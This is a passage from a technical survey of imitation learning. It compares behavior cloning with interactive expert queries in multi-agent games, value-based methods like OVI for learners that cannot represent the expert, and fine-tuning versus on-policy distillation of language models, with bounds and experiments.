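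1. Player 2 follows the expert, and player 1 follows an exploration policy. The learner records the state and player 2's action at every step.
2. After each episode, the learner adds φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ to the matrix Λ_h for each step, where a is player 1's action.
3. It plans a new exploration policy for player 1, with the reward set to zero and a bonus for unfamiliar directions.
4. After K episodes, it discards player 1's actions and fits player 2's policy to the recorded expert actions by maximum likelihood.

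It then swaps the roles to clone player 1.

The planning in step 3 uses LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Working backwards from the last step, it fits a linear function of the features to the estimated value of the next state. It then adds the bonus

(β + 1) √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a))

and caps the total at H. The part with β allows for errors in the fitted values, as in ordinary LSVI-UCB. The extra 1 acts as an artificial reward for unfamiliar features. Because the values include bonuses from later steps, player 1 will pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. When player 2 explores the coin game, the quiet room soon becomes familiar, and the bonus draws player 2 into the side room.

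LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC solves one exploration problem per player instead of MAIL-WARM's SH, and the exploration episodes are also the training data.

The first of the proof's three parts repeats the change of measure with the matrix from exploration instead of the one from expert play. This matrix sums features over episodes rather than averaging them, so it grows with experience, and the norm of a well-explored direction shrinks. The Nash gap is at most of order H times the sum of these norms over the steps, for the worst deviation, times the square root of the clone's total squared error plus a term of order dB².

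The second lemma shows that exploration makes the norms small for every deviation at once. LSVI-UCB has low regret, so no deviation would have collected much more artificial reward than the exploration policies did. The exploration policies can't have collected much either, because each visit to a direction lowers its reward. Since these rewards never rise, a deviation's reward at the end is at most its average over all K episodes. The sum of the norms is therefore at most of order √(d³H⁴B²/K).

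The third lemma shows that, at each step, the clone's expected squared error summed over all K episodes is only of order d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The usual guarantee for maximum likelihood assumes independent data, but here each exploration policy depends on earlier episodes, so the paper proves a version that allows for this dependence.

Multiplying the three factors gives a Nash gap of order

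H · √(d³H⁴B²/K) · √(dB²) = √(H⁶d⁴B⁴/K).

A gap of ε thus takes about H⁶d⁴B⁴/ε² episodes, or

H⁷d⁴B⁴/ε²

expert queries. Neither the number of states nor a concentrability coefficient appears.

The method also extends to n players, with a number of queries that grows as n⁶, and to infinite horizons. The infinite-horizon version resolves a question that Freihaut and colleagues left open, using an exploration method that Moulin and colleagues developed for single-agent problems. In this version, the artificial reward changes only when the determinant of the matrix has doubled, because more frequent changes would make the exploration policies too complex for the analysis. For two players, the query bound is of order d⁴B⁴/((1 − γ)^7.5 ε²).

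### Comparing the bounds

Setting the bounds on trajectories for cloning and for LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC equal gives

C_φ,max = B √(Hd³).

With 80 features, 10 steps and B = 1, the two bounds cross near C_φ,max = 2,260, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a deviation that always uses a single pair under one-hot features, this means the pair appears about once in 5 million recorded episodes. If the recordings cover the relevant directions better than that, cloning has the smaller bound.

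Assuming B = 1 is too optimistic, however, because informative features require a larger B. In the proof, B bounds the length of weighted sums of the vectors M(s′). The plain sum of these vectors has inner product 1 with every feature vector, because the probabilities of all next states add up to 1. No feature vector is longer than 1, so if the sum also had length at most 1, all feature vectors would be identical. For one-hot features, B is √d, which moves the crossing point with 80 features to about 20,200.

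The value of B also affects the comparison with MAIL-WARM, whose query bound is H⁷S³A³/ε². With one-hot features, the bound for LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC becomes H⁷S⁶A⁶/ε², which is much worse. With 80 features and B = √80, the bound is smaller than MAIL-WARM's once the game has more than 6,400 state-action pairs. The advantage grows quickly as states are added, because the linear bound doesn't change as long as d and B stay the same.

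### Three feature maps on a small board

The paper tests both methods on the 3 × 3 grid world from the earlier experiments, with the goal in the top right corner. It compares three ways of describing the game:

| Description | Size | Nash gap of cloning | Nash gap of LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per state-action pair | 288 features | Stays large | Falls |
| Relations between the player, the opponent and the goal | 80 features | Stays large | Falls faster |
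| Small neural network | 262 parameters | Falls to zero | Not reported |

The relational map uses 20 yes-or-no properties for each of the four actions. Sixteen of them give the directions to the opponent and to the goal. The other four record whether the player is next to the opponent or the goal, at the goal, or in a corner.

Cloning fitted its training data perfectly with the first two maps but remained exploitable. The interactive algorithm succeeded with both maps and learned faster with fewer features, as the theory predicts. However, the paper used a mixture of equilibria as the expert for cloning and a single deterministic equilibrium for the interactive algorithm, because cloning did equally badly with either expert.

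The relational features do not satisfy the linearity assumption. In one position, the player is in the middle of the bottom row and the opponent is in the bottom right corner. In another, the player is in the middle of the left column and the opponent is in the center. In both, the goal is to the northeast and not adjacent, the opponent is directly east of the player, and the player is not in a corner. All 20 properties match, but moving up leads to the center from the first position and to the top left corner from the second. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can work outside the conditions of its theorem.

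The size the paper lists for the neural network, d = 262, is its number of trainable parameters. The last layer computes a score for each action from only six numbers. The network represents the policy but not the transitions, so it does not define C_φ,max, the coefficient in the theorem. Its success therefore does not support the paper's inference that C_φ,max is small. If an opponent can force states that the expert never visits, every exactly linear description has an infinite coefficient. More likely, the network succeeded because its shared weights happened to produce good actions in the unrecorded states.

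### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four

For larger games, the paper proposes DQN-Explore-BC, which learns its own features. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that predicts the total future reward of each action. Here the reward is the artificial exploration reward, and the output of the network's second-to-last layer is the feature vector. The algorithm explores against the expert and then trains a separate network to copy the expert's actions.

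The features change as the network learns, so the algorithm periodically recomputes the matrix Λ from stored episodes. Between updates, it keeps the features used to compute the reward fixed. This version has no theoretical guarantee, because the game may not be linear in the learned features.

The two test games, Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, have known solutions, so solver programs can act as the expert. Perfect play leads to a draw in Tic-Tac-Toe and a first-player win in Connect Four. In Tic-Tac-Toe, DQN-Explore-BC lowered the Nash gap, but cloning with a neural network did not.

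Connect Four is too large to compute an exact best response, so the researchers measured how often the learned first player won against several opponents. The strongest was an approximate best response. While its position is lost, it makes random inferior moves that don't lose immediately, to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once a mistake by the learner gives this opponent a winning position, it switches to perfect play. The other opponents choose moves at random but favor those the solver rates highly, with five levels of noise.

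| Opponent | DQN-Explore-BC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

DQN-Explore-BC won more often against every opponent. The last row shows how fragile cloning is, since the clone won only about half its games against an opponent that played almost at random. At noise level 5, that opponent's choices have an average entropy of 1.69, compared with 1.95 for completely random play.

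But DQN-Explore-BC did not come close to an equilibrium. A perfect first player would win every game, while the learned policy drew or lost 79% of its games against the approximate best response. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the policy averages at least 0.79 less per game than perfect play. The gap could be larger, because some of those games may be losses and an exact best response could do better than the approximate one.

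A further experiment tested whether exploration needs a bonus. On a 5 × 5 grid, choosing actions uniformly at random worked slightly better than DQN-Explore. But random exploration did poorly in a chain-shaped game where only one sequence of actions leads to the state in which an opponent can exploit the clone. It needs about 128 attempts on average to find that sequence. DQN-Explore reached the state, and the resulting clone had a Nash gap of zero. Random exploration may be enough in short games, but the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

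Choosing between recordings and queries would be easier if the learner could calculate C_φ,max in advance. It can estimate Λ from the recordings, but the coefficient also depends on best responses, which the learner cannot compute without the rewards. The paper reports that initial attempts to estimate the coefficient failed, and suggests that the problem may be hard even with a best-response oracle. A reliable estimate would also help a learner that already has some recordings to query the expert only where those recordings provide poor coverage. LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC starts from an empty dataset and explores all directions, including those that existing recordings already cover well.

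## When the learner cannot represent the expert's policy

For a single agent, querying the expert brings no worst-case gain over cloning if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Many learners lack such a class. For example, a small neural network imitating a large one may be unable to reproduce all of the large network's choices, however much data it has. In such cases, queries can help a great deal, even without an opponent.

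### Policy, value function and reward

The guarantee for cloning relies on the first of these assumptions, and a learner might have to make do with one of the others:

- **Policy realizability:** the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy πE.
- **Value realizability:** the learner's class of value functions contains Q^πE, which gives the average total reward from taking an action in a state and letting the expert play on.
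- **Reward realizability:** the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward.

In each case the learner knows the candidates but not which one is correct.

A value function can be much simpler than the policy it belongs to. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, give an example similar to a robot acting on camera images. The robot sees an image of n black or white pixels, and a complicated rule turns the image into a hidden bit, 0 or 1. Actions 0 and 1 are both safe, while a third action forfeits all reward. The expert takes the safe action that matches the hidden bit, so a learner has to know the rule to copy the expert. With n = 20, specifying one of the possible experts takes more than a million bits.

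The value function does not depend on the rule. Whatever the image shows, both safe actions lead to a later reward of 1/2 under the expert, and the third action leads to 0. A learner that has these values can match the expert's reward without learning how the expert chooses between the safe actions.

This example shows that the expert's policy and its value function can differ in how hard they are to describe. It does not show that cloning would earn little reward, because the task is so easy that a robot that always takes action 0 earns more than the expert.

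### What the recordings leave out

A learner that has only recordings of the expert can need many of them even when the class of value functions is small. Viano and colleagues proved this for a family of two-step problems with about X states, deterministic transitions, an optimal expert and only two candidate value functions. For every such learner, there is a problem in the family where it needs on the order of X/ε trajectories to reduce its loss to ε.

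A simple problem, which is an illustration and not the paper's own construction, has all these features:

- Each episode starts at one of X junctions. One action leads to a safe room and the other to a control room, and the junctions differ in which action leads where.
- In the safe room, every action earns 1.
- In the control room there is a green and a red button. One of them earns 1 and the other earns nothing.
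- The expert always goes to the safe room, but would press the right button in the control room.

Both actions at a junction are worth 1, because the expert would earn 1 in either room. The only unknown part of the value function is which button is right, so there are two candidate value functions, however many junctions there are.

The recordings never show the control room. At a junction missing from the recordings, the learner has to guess which action leads to the safe room, and it ends up in the control room half the time. Once there, it presses the wrong button half the time. So it loses 1/4 at each missing junction, averaged over all versions of the problem.

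To make this require many trajectories, we start an episode at each junction with probability 8ε/X and start the remaining episodes in the safe room. The learner's loss then stays above ε until each junction has at least an even chance of appearing in the data. With X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that takes about 8,700 trajectories. Cloning can succeed with on the order of X/ε trajectories by learning the junctions one at a time, and knowing the two candidate value functions does not reduce that order.

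With one query in the control room, the learner would find out which button is right. It would then earn 1 from every junction without needing to know which action leads where. In the paper's construction, too, a single expert answer outside the states the expert usually visits is enough.

The theorem applies to learners without access to the environment. A learner that can run rollouts could discover which actions lead to the safe room, though it would have to try them junction by junction.

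The control room resembles the side room in the coin game, except that the learner gets there only through its own wrong turn and no opponent can send it there. With enough recordings of the junctions, the learner stops making wrong turns.

### Policies derived from value functions

Many imitation methods first learn a value function, then turn it into a policy that favors actions with higher values and gives equally valuable actions equal probability. Viano and colleagues proved that offline methods of this type can fail even with unlimited recorded trajectories. Their example has only three states, two steps and two candidate value functions, and the loss never falls below 1/4.

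The problem above gives the same figure if we keep only one junction. Both candidate value functions assign 1 to both actions there, so the derived policy picks each action half the time and enters the control room in half the episodes. No recording shows which button to press, so in one of the two versions the policy presses the wrong one at least half the time.

Ordinary cloning solves this problem after one trajectory, because it copies the turn toward the safe room. The derived policy fails because it discards the expert's choice between actions of equal value, and only that choice kept the expert out of the control room. In 500 simulations of the paper's three-state problem, the offline value-based method SPOIL kept a constant loss.

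Good coverage removes the obstacle. The paper proves a guarantee for SPOIL when the expert is optimal and its recordings cover every state that the learner's possible policies reach. The coefficient in this guarantee resembles C_max, but it depends on the learner's policies rather than an opponent's. Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

### Learning one step at a time with OVI

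Value realizability is enough when the learner can query the expert. The paper's algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), starts from the learner-weighted form of the performance difference lemma, in which the lost reward depends on Q^πE and the states the learner visits.

Q^πE is unknown, but it is among the learner's candidates. If, on the states the learner visits, no candidate gives the expert's actions a much higher average value than the learner's own actions, then the lost reward must be small.

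The difficulty is that these states change whenever the policy changes. OVI avoids this by settling the policy one step at a time, since the states at step h depend only on the rules for earlier steps. For each step h, starting with the first, it does the following:

1. The learner runs the rules it has already settled and queries the expert at the states it reaches at step h.
2. It starts with a rule that chooses uniformly among the actions.
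3. It finds the candidate value function Q under which the expert's answers outscore the current rule by the most.
4. It updates the rule as MAIL-BRO does, but multiplies the probability of each action a in state s by exp(ηQ(s, a)), with step size η, before rescaling.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for K rounds, and settles on the average of the K rules.

In the junction problem, both candidates assign equal values to the two actions at a junction, so the first rule stays uniform. About half of the episodes that start at a junction then reach the control room. Suppose the expert answers "green" there. The expert outscores the uniform rule by 0.5 under the candidate that favors green and does worse by 0.5 under the other. OVI selects the candidate that favors green, which makes pressing green more likely. With η = 0.1, the average rule after 100 rounds presses red about 7% of the time, so the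 learner loses about 0.04 in an episode that starts at a junction.

This policy earns almost as much reward as the expert but behaves quite differently, since it visits the control room half the time and the expert never does. The paper reports the same pattern in a larger synthetic problem. OVI's lost reward fell much faster than DAgger's, but its trajectories did not get closer to the expert's. DAgger, which trains the learner to match the expert's actions, did produce trajectories closer to the expert's but took longer to earn the same reward.

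### How many answers OVI needs

Let M be the number of candidate value functions, A the number of actions and R the largest total reward in an episode. OVI reaches a loss of ε with about

H⁵R⁴ ln(A) ln(M) / ε⁴

expert answers, up to smaller logarithmic terms. The number of states does not appear.

The fourth power comes from reusing the same answers in every round. The rule after K rounds depends on K choices among M candidates, so up to M^K rules are possible, and the learner's estimates have to be accurate for all of them. The number of answers needed is proportional to K ln(M)/ε², and K has to grow as 1/ε². If every average of candidates is also a candidate, the K choices amount to a single choice, and the number of answers needed drops to order 1/ε². Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally have this property.

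Two variants improve the rate for other classes:

| Method | Expert answers | Learner's episodes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVI | Order 1/ε⁴ | Order 1/ε⁴ | Slow rate |
| OVI+ | Order 1/ε² | Order 1/ε⁴ | Many episodes |
| Q-OVI | Order 1/ε² | Order 1/ε² | Has to enumerate the value functions |

OVI+ keeps the expert's answers for all rounds but collects new episodes to evaluate each new rule. Q-OVI reverses the roles, so that the value function changes gradually and the policy responds to it. The reversal requires listing all candidate value functions, or a fine grid of them, which is impractical for neural networks.

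Whether OVI needs less data than cloning depends on the number of states and the accuracy. For the junction problem with ε = 0.1, the formula for OVI gives about 154,000 answers, while the offline lower bound is of order 10X trajectories. Ignoring constants, OVI's figure is below the offline bound when X is above roughly 15,000, and OVI+'s is below it when X is above roughly 55. But for a fixed number of states, the offline requirement grows only as 1/ε, so cloning needs less data than OVI or OVI+ once ε is small enough.

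When the expert is optimal, value-based learning never requires a larger class than policy-based learning. The learner can turn each candidate policy into a value function that assigns R to the actions the policy might take and 0 to all others. Viano and colleagues show that OVI works with these functions even though they are not the true values.

The conversion fails for experts that make mistakes. If an expert takes a good action 90% of the time and a worthless one 10% of the time, the converted function assigns both the same value. A policy derived from it takes each action half the time and earns 0.4 less reward per step than the expert.

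### Knowing only the reward

A still weaker condition assumes only that the learner's class contains the reward function. Joshi and colleagues showed in 2026 that this is enough for problems with a single decision, even when the learner has only recordings. It is not enough when there are two decisions. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step problems in which a learner that knows the reward exactly and can query the expert throughout still needs on the order of X/ε episodes.

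A learner can know from the reward which states are good without knowing which actions lead to them. Suppose one action at each of X junctions leads to a treasure room and the other to an empty one. A learner that knows the treasure is worth 1 still has to find the right action at every junction, either by querying the expert or by trying an action and seeing where it leads. Finding the right action at one junction doesn't help it at the next. A value function would contain this information, but a class that covers every possible arrangement of the junctions would need 2^X value functions.

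For problems with more than one step, the results fit together as follows. "Enough" means that the data requirement need not grow with the number of states if the class is small:

| The learner's class contains | Recordings only | Recordings replaced by expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Not enough | Not enough |
| The expert's value function | Not enough | Enough, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Enough, with cloning | Enough, with DAgger |

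The "not enough" entries for the reward assume the learner does not know the transitions. A learner that knows them can work out for itself which action leads to the treasure.

### Shrinking the learner's network

To see whether this matters in practice, Viano and colleagues trained small networks to imitate larger ones in four standard control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum. All the networks had two hidden layers, with 64 neurons per layer for the expert and 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 for the learners. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories. For interactive methods, the expert labeled one of the learner's trajectories in each of 10 rounds. Each test used 50 random seeds.

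Cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks at width 64, where the learner could represent the expert's policy, but both got worse as the network shrank. OVI had the best results across the range of widths and still performed well with only two neurons per layer. SPOIL, which uses value functions but no queries, generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

The source of the benefit varied by task. In CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods clearly beat the two policy-based ones. In Pendulum and LunarLander, the two interactive methods did best, so queries seem to have mattered more there than value functions.

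The experiments follow the theory only loosely. The researchers used a version of OVI with one policy for all steps and found that it worked better when they added states from expert trajectories to the learner's own. A narrow network also restricts the value functions a learner can represent, and the researchers did not check whether the expert's value function was still one of them. The results support using value functions and queries for small learners, but they do not show that value realizability is why these methods help.

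The paper suggests that OVI could also suit language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A value function estimates how likely a partial answer is to end up correct, and OVI can choose one token at a time instead of searching through all complete answers. The paper leaves open whether this works in practice. Other researchers have directly compared recordings with queries for language models.

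### Fine-tuning and distillation of language models

Language models learn from other models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student model learns to reproduce answers that an expert, or teacher, has written. This is behavior cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher reports how probable it finds them. The student then reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

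ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

over the student's own answers. This penalizes answers that the teacher would rarely give, but the student need not reproduce everything the teacher might write.

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning on a teacher's answers with on-policy distillation, using arithmetic puzzles and mathematical problems. To ensure that the student could represent the teacher, they created the teacher by training a copy of the student's base model with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning matched the teacher's accuracy on every task. On-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster, as expected from the single-agent theory for realizable experts.

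Fine-tuning on other sources gave much worse results. The researchers used correct solutions as demonstrations for the puzzles. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of them. In both cases the student performed well below its source. Training on the DeepSeek answers also lowered the student's score on a general knowledge test by more than 2 points, compared with at most half a point when it learned from a related model.

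These comparisons varied more than realizability. A teacher made from the student's base model also writes in a style close to the student's, which may make its answers easier to learn. For the sources that the student could not represent, the comparison included only fine-tuning, so it does not show that on-policy distillation would have closed the gap. As evidence that it would, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which distillation from much larger teachers beat fine-tuning.

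### Useful answers that the expert rarely gives

A student that cannot copy its teacher may still do almost as well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a model about one-eightieth its size that had learned from it. Their accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition differed by about 5.5 percentage points. But the difference in their answer lengths alone implies a total variation distance of at least 30%. A guarantee based on that distance would allow a loss of at least 30 points, which is too loose to show how good the student is.

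The paper therefore asks how much data a student needs to earn a high reward, whether or not it resembles the teacher. Its lower bound for offline learning involves only a single decision, so errors cannot compound. There are several prompts, each with three possible answers:

- The first answer is always correct, but the student is unable to give it.
- One of the other two answers is correct and the other is wrong. Which is which varies independently from prompt to prompt.
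- The expert gives the first answer with probability 1 − 1/C, and the correct one of the other two with probability 1/C.

The expert and the best student are both always right, but only one demonstration in C helps the student, because the others show an answer it cannot give. With 20 equally likely prompts and C = 100, one demonstration in 2,000 is useful for a given prompt, on average. After 2,000 demonstrations, the student still has no useful demonstration for about 37% of the prompts. It guesses on those and is wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is about 18%.

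In general, with N demonstrations, any offline learner's loss is at least of order C ln|Π|/N, up to a constant ceiling. Here |Π| is the number of policies the student can represent, and C is the largest ratio of the best student's probability of an answer to the expert's. A student that could give the first answer would avoid the problem by copying it.

C enters the bound in the same way as C_max does in games, because in both cases the learner has to wait for a rare, useful recording. In games such a recording is rare because the state is rare, whereas here the recordings cover every prompt well but few contain an answer the learner can produce.

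Interaction helps in this example because the student can propose one of its own answers and see what probability the expert assigns to it. A probability of 1/C means the answer is correct, and 0 means it is wrong. In DAgger, the expert instead replies with an action. Asking it to answer the same prompts again would produce the same mixture of useful and useless demonstrations as the recordings.

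### When the expert's score is a good guide

An expert's probabilities also reflect things that have nothing to do with correctness, such as length and style. Zhang and colleagues state a condition under which a student can still rely on them. Let f be the score that the student tries to maximize, for instance the logarithm of the expert's probability. For any α > 0, we can write the score of answer y to prompt x as

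f = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x),

where r is the reward, h is whatever else the expert prefers, and b depends only on the prompt. Now take a student whose average score is within ε of the best possible. Its reward could be low only if it made up for this with a higher h. If no such student gains more than δ in h compared with the best student, the loss in reward is at most (ε + δ)/α.

In a small example of what can go wrong, each answer is a point in the plane and has reward 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The expert's answers scatter around (−2, 2), and each student's answers scatter in the same way around that student's own center.

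If the student can only choose centers on the vertical line through 0, the closest it can get to the expert is (0, 2), and it earns the reward 97.7% of the time. If its center must have equal coordinates, the closest point is (0, 0), and it earns the reward only half the time. A center of (2, 2) would earn far more, but it is further from the expert. In this second case, the student has to give up height, which affects the reward, to get closer to the expert's horizontal position, which doesn't.

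The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the bound follows from it by simple rearrangement. A learner also cannot check it without knowing the rewards. The condition is more useful for explaining afterwards why one teacher worked better than another.

The paper tests this with two 7-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's accuracy on AIME problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The researchers used 162 saved versions of the student to estimate (ε + δ)/α for each teacher. The estimate was smaller for Skywork, the better teacher, at every ε, as the theory predicts, though two teachers are a small sample.

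The paper's guarantee of finding a high-scoring student with a limited number of queries also depends on another form of coverage. The base model, which is the student before training, must give the best student's answers reasonably often. If it almost never produces a good answer, the expert has nothing useful to score. In the three-answer example, a base model that picks evenly between the two available answers has a coverage coefficient of 2, however large C is.

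### Closeness to the teacher as the goal

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They also allow students that cannot represent the teacher, but find that recordings of the teacher can be as good as queries, and sometimes far better.

The analysis separates who generates the responses from what the teacher reveals about them. If the teacher reveals its probabilities for every action at each step, the best achievable guarantee is of the same order whether the student or the teacher generates the responses. If it reveals only the probability of the action taken, teacher-generated responses still achieve this order, under a stronger coverage assumption. In that case, student-generated responses can require more data, by a factor of up to the number of actions.

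The teacher's responses show which action it favors, while a student that sees only the scores of its own actions may have to try a great many to find that one. In the three-answer example, the scores are more useful than the responses, because the student cannot produce the answer the teacher favors.

The two papers also differ in their goals, since Zhang and colleagues measure reward and Liu and colleagues measure the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. For single-action scores, Liu and colleagues assume that, for some constant B, the teacher's probability of giving each response is at least e^(−B) times any student's. The three-answer example violates this assumption because the teacher never gives the wrong answer and some students do.

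Giving the wrong answer a tiny probability would satisfy the assumption but would not produce a conflict. Ignoring smaller terms, the guarantee bounds the learned student's divergence by a constant times B(L + ln|Π|/N), where L is the best student's divergence. In the example with C = 100, L is ln 100, about 4.6. But the assumption caps every student's divergence at B, so the bound holds for every student, including one that is always wrong. The guarantee is informative only when some student comes close to matching the teacher.

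Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in common on-policy objectives, including those modeled on DAgger. These objectives compare candidate students on states that earlier students visited. Suppose a poor student visits an unusual state in every episode and has a loss of 5 there. A good student has a loss of 10 in that state but visits it only once in 1,000 episodes, so its average loss on its own episodes is 0.01. On the poor student's episodes, the good student's loss is twice the poor one's. Training that starts with the poor student can therefore keep choosing it indefinitely, even though the teacher reveals all its probabilities. This cannot happen when the class contains the teacher's policy, which has no loss in any state.

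The remedy is to give a state less weight the more rarely the student being evaluated would reach it. In the example, the unusual state would get a weight of 1/1,000 when the learner evaluates the good student. The paper's algorithm also caps the total loss from each episode and chooses at random which student acts, favoring those with lower losses so far. This achieves the best possible order of error for full teacher feedback. But the algorithm keeps a separate weight for every student in the class, which is impossible for neural networks, and the paper leaves a practical version to future work.
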